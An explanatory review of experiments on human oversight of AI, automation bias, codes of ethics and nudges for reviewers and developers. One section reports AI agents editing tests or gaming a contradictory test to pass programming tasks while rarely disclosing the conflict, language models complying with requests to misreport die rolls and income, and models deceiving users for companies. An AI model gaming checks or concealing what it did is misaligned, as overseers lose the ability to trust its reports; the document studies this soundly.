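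In the experiment with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled highly sensitive. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

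By following the label, physicians made it look accurate. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, only because fewer of the others were given the drug. To test whether the label was accurate, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group. But the average physician left only about three patients labelled highly sensitive untreated, too few for a useful comparison.

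Lack of evidence is a weaker explanation for the errors in the experiment with 118 physicians, where the drug had no effect and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave the drug to 37% of the patients labelled less sensitive, so on average they saw about 11 treated and 19 untreated patients in that group, with the same recovery rate. They still rated the drug's effectiveness at 47 for these patients and 68 for those labelled highly sensitive, though the correct rating was zero. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality, in which a drug seems to work because people often take it and often recover.

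This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, because the team had already found the same pattern in members of the public without explicitly describing the patient labels as coming from an AI. The wrong label alone may have misled people, whatever its source. In the experiment that measured physicians' attitudes to AI and their trust in this system, neither affected how often they gave the drug.

Unlike practising physicians, the participants also had no patient history or colleagues to consult, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Physicians have good reason to follow established classifications, which usually draw on far more evidence than one doctor sees. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people learn from outcomes than about how often a practising doctor would give a useless drug.

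### When correcting the AI takes effort

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's errors if doing so took extra effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues ran the experiment with online workers and reported it in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). Each participant checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

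Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right one. The extra effort made the second group less willing to override the AI. They made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. They handled 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for the first group, and a fuller statistical analysis found no difference in accuracy.

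Whether that is good depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much each error matters. Only the last seven figures counted towards the scores, and four of those were wrong. With a more reliable AI, reducing false overrides would matter more, and a little effort might improve total accuracy. But the effort would also let through more of the remaining errors, which is dangerous if a missed error does much more harm than a false override.

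Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying a definition from the instructions. In one table the AI's figure was right, but understanding why required specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did showing people three correct or three wrong suggestions at the start. Many of these failures probably came from a lack of knowledge, which neither a bonus nor a warning would provide.

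Beck and colleagues also surveyed some participants' attitudes to AI a week earlier. Sceptics were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. Distrust helped because four in seven of the AI's suggestions were wrong. If the AI were nearly always right, the same sceptics might do more harm than good, so the result doesn't mean that a bank should hire people who dislike AI.

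### Averages across 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons in all.

To put different kinds of score on one scale, they used Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how much scores typically vary, with a small correction for sample size:

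g = (average score with human and AI together − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation.

A positive g means that the combination did better. People with AI advice did considerably better than people working alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 74% of people without it. But on average the combination did slightly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

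If people decide better with an AI than without it, that is only weak evidence for human oversight. As Steyvers and Kumar point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people can improve simply by always following an AI that is better than they are, in which case involving them does not improve performance. A bank that already has a scoring system needs to know whether its clerk and the system together make better decisions than the system alone.

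Whether combining people with AI helped depended strongly on which was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46 over people alone). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). This fits Bainbridge's warning about asking operators to check a computer that does their job better than they do.

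Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks that had the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The AI alone made 27 errors per 100 pictures and people using it made 10, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its errors. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. That was four points below the AI alone, because people wrongly overrode the AI more often than they corrected it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

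Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and neither did the type of participant. On tasks with a fixed set of options, which include most decisions about people, the two together did worse than the better of human or AI alone (g = −0.27). On tasks such as writing or making images they did better (g = 0.19), though that gain could have been due to chance. Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages can't predict how a particular clerk would perform.

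Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the meta-analysis's overall result is too pessimistic. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback. The effect size (g) for people working with AI, compared with the better of human or AI alone, was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. Explanations seemed to help when people also received feedback (0.30) and to do harm when they didn't (−0.31).

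This is a plausible account of why explanations have disappointed. A reviewer who never learns whether the AI was right can't tell a good explanation from a merely convincing one. But the comparison is between different studies, none of which varied feedback by design. The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* received feedback after every patient and still misjudged the drug. They saw only the outcome of the treatment they chose, and patients recovered partly at random, which makes learning harder. Berger and colleagues caution that feedback helps less when it is noisy or delayed. A bank's reviewers would also get incomplete feedback, because the bank can't tell them whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

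AI has also improved since mid-2023. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists comparisons in which language models outperformed physicians at gathering information, diagnosing patients, choosing cost-effective tests and recommending treatments. If the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found still holds, human review now makes results worse on many tasks where it once made them better. The break-even rule implies the same. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that none of the earlier face-matching experiments it reviewed found people with AI help to be more accurate than the AI alone.

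As models get stronger, reviewers will find it increasingly hard to add anything if they have the same information as the model. They remain useful when they have information the model lacks, as the clerk with the bank statements did.

### Experiments in which review helped

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, report that showing reviewers an AI's bias made their own decisions fairer. The researchers asked 48 Americans without legal expertise, half of them Black and half white, to grant or deny parole. The candidates' profiles came from an altered version of the COMPAS data in which race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The recommendations were right exactly half the time,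 and the charts were random.

For each participant, the researchers measured the gap between accuracy on Black candidates and accuracy on white candidates. The average gap was 27 percentage points without AI, 17 with recommendations and 11 with both recommendations and charts. The gap between male and female candidates shrank in much the same way. Participants' accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, so fairness appeared to improve without a loss of accuracy.

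The different numbers of decisions seriously weaken this result. When a participant judges only four Black and four white candidates, one extra mistake in one group creates a gap of 25 percentage points. If a participant treated both groups alike and was right 60% of the time, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16, and 14 over 32. These figures are close to the reported ones, so the gap might have shrunk without any change in how participants treated the candidates. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not significantly affect their results, but the calculation above suggests otherwise. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of decisions would show whether they did.

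The same problem may affect the finding that precision, the share of parole denials that were right, rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the charts. Half of the candidates in every condition had reoffended. When half of a group has reoffended, people who are right 60% of the time must be right in more than half of their denials overall, so the 45% figure probably comes from averaging percentages that were each based on very few decisions. The charts also made the system harder to use and did not significantly change how often participants agreed with the AI.

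There is stronger evidence that reviewers can help in experiments that are better known for showing how they fail. The birds task is one example. The others appear when people's results are set against what the AI's advice would have achieved by itself:

| Experiment | AI's advice alone | People alone | People with the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird pictures (in Vaccaro and colleagues) | 73% | 81% | 90% |
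| Fake hotel reviews (in Vaccaro and colleagues) | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Emissions figures (Beck and colleagues) | 43% | Not measured | 66–68% |
| Parole decisions (Daish and colleagues) | 50% | 60% | 59–60% |
| Diagnoses with planted errors (Qazi and colleagues) | About 50% | Not measured | 76% |

The 50% figure for the diagnosis trial is based on the assumption that each planted error made the AI's leading diagnosis wrong. On that assumption, the physicians corrected many of the errors. If they did as well as the other group on the three cases with correct advice, they chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. So the physicians made this faulty system safer, even though its errors also made them worse at diagnosis. A hospital would be reckless to let such a system diagnose patients by itself, but patients might be safer still if their physicians never saw its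 advice.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

These improvements were measured with AI that was wrong very often. Researchers plant many errors so that they have enough to measure, but a reviewer can correct as many errors as they introduce far more easily when half of an AI's outputs are wrong than when one in a hundred is. Reviewers may also both catch a smaller share of errors and wrongly override fewer correct outputs when errors are rare, so these figures may not apply to a system that makes few mistakes. To test this, researchers would need to give each person many more cases or plant errors in real workloads.

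The stakes were also low. In the hiring and lending experiment, professionals earned about €4 to €6 on average, and their choices also decided what small sum an applicant received, but nobody lost a job or a home. A small cash bonus can't reproduce a manager's displeasure or the fear of a lawsuit. Higher stakes could make reviewers more careful, or more deferential if contradicting the system is the choice they would later have to justify.

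In most of these tasks, people also lack the information that might make them useful. In the hiring and lending experiment, professionals saw only the facts that the AI used. When interviewed, they thought they were good at judging an applicant's particular circumstances, and they doubted that an AI could rate an interview. They may have overestimated their ability, but the experiment did not test it.

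Short experiments can't show the effects of habit either. A typical session has 30 cases, which would take the bank's clerk two hours at four minutes a file. After six months, feedback and practice might have taught the clerk which kinds of applicant the system misjudges, or routine and a full queue might have led the clerk to stop opening the bank statements.

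## Experiments on codes of ethics, reminders and instructions

Researchers can test whether a code of ethics, a reminder or an instruction changes behaviour by giving it to a randomly chosen group and comparing them with people who did not receive it. They can run similar tests on AI models, which often receive ethical principles as written instructions.

### Developers given a code of ethics

The ACM, a computing association, intends its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested it in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer and read 11 vignettes describing dilemmas at work, most of them based on questions that developers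 had posted online. For each vignette, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

About half of the participants learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code. They saw a short version and could open the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any vignette, among either students or professionals. Website logs showed that two students had not spent time with the code, and excluding them did not change the result.

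One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less only during regulators' tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had the code (43%) chose to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't (38%). In another vignette, participants could copy company data to a personal hard drive to work at home or stay late at the office. Of the 63 students, 59 chose to stay late, so the code could have improved very few of their decisions.

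The groups were too small to show that the code has no effect. The counts for the emissions vignette give a 95% confidence interval from 13 percentage points fewer professionals cheating with the code to 24 points more. A 13-point drop would easily justify the small effort of circulating a document. But the result makes a very large benefit unlikely, at least for that dilemma. McNamara and colleagues also cite six earlier studies, in other fields, that found fewer unethical decisions where people had a code, and two that found no effect.

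The comparison group had also received an ethical message, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a sentence about high standards. Each vignette pointed out the dilemma and offered two ways to resolve it. Developers at work may not notice a dilemma, and if a code helps mainly by making them notice, the vignettes would not measure that benefit. The vignettes could also make a code look more effective than it is, because it is easier to say one would act ethically than to do so under a deadline.

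Knowing about a real case may matter more than having a code of ethics. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had chosen to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Only one professional mentioned it. McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers connect their decisions to well-known scandals. But the researchers did not choose at random who knew about the scandal. Students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, and recognising the scandal also makes it obvious which answer looks bad.

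### Engineers reminded about bias

The field experiment in *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) measured what roughly 400 machine-learning engineers built rather than what they intended. Each engineer developed an algorithm to predict people's maths scores from job application details and applied it to 20,000 people. Most of the engineers were taking a university machine-learning course, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers had everyone's real test scores, so they could measure the errors exactly. They also ran the algorithms on candidates who were identical except for gender.

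The experiment varied the training data and the help that engineers received. In its registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the biased data as a "dataset of convenience" that underrepresented some people in line with stereotypes about who is good at maths.

| Training data | Help given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | The baseline |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and engineers worked longer |
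| Biased | A non-technical reminder that the data might be biased | Better accuracy, mainly through lower variance |
| Biased | The reminder and a jargon-free paper on correcting unrepresentative samples | Less bias from engineers who understood the paper, but most didn't follow it |

The reminder's effect is easy to misread, because an algorithm can become more accurate without becoming fairer. An algorithm's errors have an average, which is its bias, and they also scatter around that average, which is their variance. The two add up:

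average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors.

In a hypothetical example, an algorithm predicts women's scores 10 points too low on average, and these errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. If a reminder leads the engineer to cut the standard deviation to 15, the average squared error falls by 35%, to 10² + 15² = 325, but the predictions for women are still 10 points too low on average.

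A likely explanation is that the reminder made engineers more careful in general. A careful engineer tests an algorithm on data held back from training, which exposes erratic predictions. But if the held-back data come from the same biased sample, the test won't reveal what the sample leaves out. In the loan example, a reminder might give the bank a steadier scoring model that still underrates self-employed people like the carpenter.

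To remove the bias, engineers needed better data or a method of correcting for the gaps. The jargon-free paper offered such a method, but most of those who received it didn't follow the advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder. The success of those who understood the paper is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment, because understanding wasn't randomly assigned and they may already have been better engineers.

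About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers putting in more effort and responding more strongly to rewards, presumably because an extra hour achieved more with good data. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. But two men's prediction errors tended to be alike, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy.

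These engineers had a reason to remove bias because their grades or prizes depended on accuracy for a representative group of people. A bank's developers may have only its own past loans to test against. If those records contain few self-employed borrowers, a model can score well on them while misjudging such borrowers, and the developers may gain nothing by fixing it. A reminder might therefore achieve less in a company than it did in this experiment.

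Ethical arguments can also change decisions for the worse. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, asked Americans with management experience whether companies should adopt AI for hiring and lending. In both cases the AI produced smaller gaps between groups than the existing process did. Managers who read an opinion article arguing that AI can't be fully rid of bias were 0.28 standard deviations less willing to recommend the AI, and expected more lawsuits. An article arguing that algorithms may be less biased than people raised recommendations by 0.19 standard deviations, and figures on the existing process raised them by 0.65. The companies were imaginary, but the results show that an argument about fairness can lead managers towards the less fair option, and that a comparison with current practice may help more.

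### People who cheat through a machine

Staff increasingly delegate tasks to AI systems, which gives them a new way to act unethically. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this, with more than 8,000 participants according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the basic task, a participant saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totalled 35, so reporting ten sixes earned an extra 25 cents.

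Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. Honesty depended on how they had to instruct the machine:

| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what the machine should report for each roll | About 75% |
| Wrote instructions in ordinary language | About 75% |
| Chose one of three datasets to train the machine | About 50% |
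| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral discomfort of cheating. Participants who write a rule that reports every roll as a six have to spell out the lie, but those who turn a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine and claim they didn't ask for dishonesty.

The dial probably exaggerates the effect. It had seven settings, and only the one at the "accuracy" end counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. But random choice can't explain everything. At least a quarter of participants chose the setting for maximum profit, about twice as many as expected by chance, and the results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of categories.

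This suggests that the form of staff instructions may matter as much as the content of an organisation's code of ethics. A bank manager might hesitate to write "refuse applicants with irregular incomes", but may set a system to "maximise profit" without ever considering how it will affect the carpenter.

### Machines asked to cheat

In further experiments, Köbis and colleagues passed people's written instructions to other people and to language models. The human agents earned a bonus for following them. On the die rolls, 42% of people followed instructions to cheat as much as possible, compared with 93% of the responses from GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. In a second task, participants declared income, which the researchers taxed at 35%, with the tax going to the Red Cross. 26% of people and 61% of GPT-4's responses complied with requests to declare nothing.

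In the working paper by Köbis and colleagues, both people and GPT-4 declared the full income 35% of the time when asked to declare nothing. But 39% of people declared part of the income, which GPT-4 did only 4% of the time. The tax result therefore doesn't mean that people were more honest, because many of those who didn't fully comply still cheated by a smaller amount.

The researchers then tested whether an ethical message would stop the models from complying. A general message, based on values that leading AI companies profess, read "remember that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity". A specific reminder described reporting the die roll inaccurately as a form of dishonesty. A prohibition read "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They placed each message either in the system prompt, which contains an operator's standing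 instructions to a model, or at the end of the user's request.

Without a message, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating on the die rolls, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. GPT-4 refused most of them when given any of the messages, wherever the message appeared. The three newer models still complied with most of them unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's request. Across the four models, placing the prohibition there cut the odds of compliance by more than 99%.

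In the tax task, the same arrangement worked best, cutting the odds by 94%. But every message, even the general one, produced mostly honest responses from all models except Llama when placed at the end of the request. The specific reminder had no significant effect in the system prompt. So position mattered as well as wording, and specific wording helped less consistently than in the die-roll task.

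### Newer models

All four models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a related test on models from 2026. They gave AI agents 20 small programming tasks that the agents could not complete honestly. Each task came with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. An agent could pass every test only by editing the tests or writing code to satisfy the faulty one, and Ozer and Nti counted both as cheating.

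Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of attempts, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%. These three recognised the conflict between the specification and the test in their written reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it in only 27% of attempts. A notice that a human auditor would review every change had no significant effect after the researchers corrected for the number of statistical tests. In a follow-up with seven models, they added one sentence stating that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, and no cheating occurred in any of the 280 attempts.

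That sentence contained no ethical language. The original instructions told agents to follow the specification but also that a task counted as accepted only when every test passed, so some of the "cheating" may have been a choice between conflicting orders, which the added sentence resolved. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a user had asked the models to misbehave, and a similar clarification might not have stopped them.

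The same models had answered questions about workplace dilemmas, much like the developers in McNamara and colleagues' study. Answering as themselves, they chose a shortcut in 1 of 700 cases. GPT-5.6 never chose one, yet it cheated in most of the programming tasks. An organisation that tests an AI system by asking what it would do could therefore badly misjudge it, though this doesn't prove that developers' answers are equally misleading.

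Differences between models can also be much larger than the effect of a message. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), each AI agent worked beside another that was honest, cheated or stayed silent. Neither Claude model cheated, whatever its peer did. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated, though it never read its peer's messages. DeepSeek V4 Pro responded strongly to its peer, cheating 45% of the time beside an honest one, 78% beside a silent one and 98% beside a cheat. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) also found large differences in deception among 18 models acting for companies that preferred to deny users something they were owed. Further training for honesty reduced the deception. A bank that uses AI agents may therefore gain more from choosing or training a model carefully than from adding principles to its instructions.

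### General and specific instructions

These experiments suggest, but do not establish, that specific instructions change behaviour and general ones don't. The ACM code had no detectable effect on developers' choices, and a general reminder did little to reduce engineers' bias. In the die-roll task, three of the four models still complied with most requests to cheat when given the general message, whereas an explicit ban in the right place stopped most of the cheating.

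The ACM code is much more specific than a sentence about strong ethical standards, yet it did no better. Most of the engineers given specific technical guidance did worse than those given only a general reminder. The most effective message in Köbis and colleagues' experiments was specific, but it was also an outright ban placed right after the request, so it is unclear how much its specificity contributed. *Truthgate* (2026) found that a single sentence in the system prompt removed most of one recent model's cheating on programming tasks, even when the sentence only stated the norm.

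The experiments also measured different things: developers' intentions, errors in engineers' algorithms, and whether models followed instructions. A language model receives its instructions with each request, whereas a developer may have read the company's code of ethics once, years ago. A prompt that works on a model is therefore weak evidence that similar wording would work on staff.

The results suggest that an instruction is more likely to help if it settles a question the recipient would otherwise have to decide, and if the recipient knows how to carry it out. The sentence giving priority to the specification met both conditions. The paper on correcting samples met the second only for engineers who understood it. A principle such as fairness often fails the first because it leaves the recipient to decide what to do.

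Task-specific prohibitions are also harder to write. Köbis and colleagues find their result discouraging because a general message could cover every task, while someone has to write a separate prohibition for each one. The writer must also know in advance where things will go wrong, as with a specific warning label for the bank's clerk. That is much easier for a die roll than for a loan.

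## Experiments on nudges for reviewers and developers

Researchers have run hundreds of trials of nudges on taxpayers, patients, shoppers and others, but only a handful, all small, on people who review or build AI systems. The larger literature gives some idea of the average effect of a nudge and of how much small trials can exaggerate it.

### How large nudge effects usually are

A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found that nudges had an average effect of d = 0.43 (d is on almost the same scale as Hedges' g). *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, describes this effect as small to medium. It means that the average person who received a nudge would do better than about 67% of people who didn't.

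Publication bias may explain much of that average. It arises when trials that found an effect are more likely to be published than trials that didn't. In an invented example, a reminder raises the share of people who return a form from 20% to 22%. Many teams test it, each with 200 people who get the reminder and 200 who don't. With groups this small, results vary so much by chance that only a rise of about 8 points or more is statistically significant. If journals print only the significant results, every published trial will show at least about four times the true effect, although nobody has reported a false number. With 20,000 people in each group, nearly every trial would be significant, and the published average would be close to 2 points.

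Mertens and colleagues found moderate publication bias in their sample but still concluded that nudging works. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data and corrected for the bias by averaging over several models of how it might operate. They then found no evidence that nudges have any effect. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, reached a milder conclusion that allows for some nudges working well in some settings.

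*The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* warns that such corrections give a wrong estimate if they assume the wrong amount of bias, and that nudge studies differ too much for their average to mean much. Correcting for bias also weakens the evidence for effects beyond nudging. When *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* applied this kind of correction across psychology, the median probability that an effect exists fell from 0.97 to 0.53.

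DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem by including every trial run by two of the largest American nudge units, which test nudges for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people, and the average nudge raised take-up, the share of people who did what it encouraged, by 1.4 percentage points. In trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges themselves. For example, academics could more often approach people in person, while agencies relied on letters. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the units' results, most overestimated the effects, but those who worked with nudges professionally were almost exactly right.

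An extra 1.4 percentage points is worthwhile when a letter goes to a million people. But if the yellow label raised the bank clerk's catch rate by the same amount, she would correct only about one more in every 70 wrong refusals. The label is also harder to make effective than the letter, because an agency usually wants the same response from everybody, whereas the clerk should reverse some recommendations and leave others alone.

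### Making reviewers think first

Cognitive forcing tries to make people examine each recommendation more closely, rather than trust all of them less. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) first tested it as a remedy for overreliance on AI. The 199 online participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were correct about three-quarters of the time. Its wrong suggestions missed the main source of carbohydrate, which participants could see for themselves.

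Of the three forcing designs, one hid the AI's suggestion until the participant clicked a button, one made participants answer on their own before seeing it, and one made them wait 30 seconds for it. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

| Share of answers | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
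| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Does not apply | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people without any AI still did much better on those questions. Accuracy over all questions barely changed. A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so these averages imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing therefore seems to have made people reject more advice, both good and bad, much as a general warning might. On these rough figures, it would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than about one time in five. If the AI were wrong one time in twenty, participants would gain about 1 percentage point of accuracy by catching errors and lose nearly 5 by rejecting good suggestions.

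Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so a bank that let its clerks choose their favourite screen might end up with the least safe one. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy demanding thought became better at choosing the ideal replacement when the AI was wrong (from 2% to 11%), while others showed no clear improvement (from 3% to 6%). Both groups improved by similar amounts at the simpler step of finding the right ingredient.

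Later tests have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to be violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

### A traffic light for medical advice

Qazi and colleagues found in an earlier trial that planted errors in an AI's recommendations lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. In June 2026 they published a trial of a nudge meant to reduce this effect, with 72 physicians who had trained in using AI. As before, the physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional AI advice. This time the advice came from ChatGPT-5.1 and contained planted errors in three cases for every physician. One group also saw two extra cues beside the advice.

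The simpler cue, an anchor, stated how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests. The other was a traffic light with a numerical rating for each case. In Qazi and colleagues' preregistered design, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it reached 100%, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% would average 80% and produce a red light.

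Qazi and colleagues found that physicians with the two cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval ranges from a slight benefit to a very large one. The score depends heavily on getting the diagnosis right. Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial records, lists 18 points for the most accurate leading diagnosis and 1 point for each correct supporting finding.

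It is doubtful whether the traffic light is a nudge, because it also tells physicians that other models' outputs cast doubt on this particular recommendation. A physician who hears the same doubt from three colleagues has more evidence than before and may be right to change her mind, however they express it. The anchor is the same for every case, so it is closer to the bank's yellow label.

Because one group received both cues and the other neither, the trial can't separate the effects of colour, anchor and information. A follow-up could give one group the anchor alone, another the models' ratings in plain black text, and a third the same ratings with the traffic light. If plain text worked as well as the traffic light, the improvement would have come from the information in the ratings. Most of it probably did, because an anchor that never varies can't help physicians find the three bad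 recommendations.

If three models can detect a bad recommendation, a hospital could change the system instead of nudging its users. It could withhold any advice that gets a red light, or have the AI produce it again, without relying on a tired physician to notice the light.

The planted errors may also have made the light seem more useful than it would be on a ward. GPT-5.1 was rating recommendations that people had altered to contain flaws, so it was often rating answers it would not have given itself. A model is less likely to flag its own natural mistakes, and models trained on similar material may make the same ones. The light could then be green beside a wrong diagnosis, which might be worse for the patient than no light.

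### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In a study of an AI that classifies heart sounds, reviewers got no second opinion. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants (30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students) to judge 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's verdict before each recording. The other half listened and gave their own verdict first, then saw the AI's and could change their answer.

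All of them had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell along with the AI's, from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten, and forming a view first did not prevent this. On the last ten, participants who formed a view first were right 52% of the time, close to chance, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's verdict first. The 95% confidence interval for this difference, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, runs from about 2 percentage points in favour of forming a view first to 27 points against it. The study therefore doesn't establish that forming a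 view first does harm, but it suggests that any benefit is very small when the AI has failed completely.

The answers participants gave before seeing the AI's were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so some participants must have dropped a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Participants still became less confident in their own answers, and this confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. If so, an accuracy figure like the one in the physicians' trial could backfire where the AI performs worse in use than it did in testing.

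Only 6 of the 48 participants said afterwards without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers may be better placed than physicians to spot a malfunction, because they can monitor the AI's output across many patients.

The study represents clinical work imperfectly because almost half of the participants had no professional experience, none of them could examine the patient, and few real systems fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases. The mismatched pictures appeared only in the last ten recordings, so their effect can't be separated from that of the AI's errors.

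Still, the contrast with the meal photos suggests that cognitive forcing might help when people can easily check the AI's answer. Participants who looked again at a plate could see the bread that the AI had missed, while physicians who were unsure about a faint murmur could listen again and remain unsure. *AI Watchdog* cites supporting evidence from five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced reliance on bad advice only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. The bank's clerk is more like the meal participants if the carpenter's statements plainly show enough income, and more like the physicians if the decision depends on a forecast of next year's orders.

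### Notifications for people who build models

A developer can often act on a warning more easily than a reviewer, for example by removing a variable from a model. *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (2024) describes an add-on for JupyterLab, a programming environment that many data scientists use. The add-on analyses code while the user writes it and traces where each piece of data came from, so it can notify the user when a model uses a protected characteristic such as race, or a variable that can act as a proxy for one, such as a postcode. It also notifies the user about missing data and differences in how well the model works for different groups.

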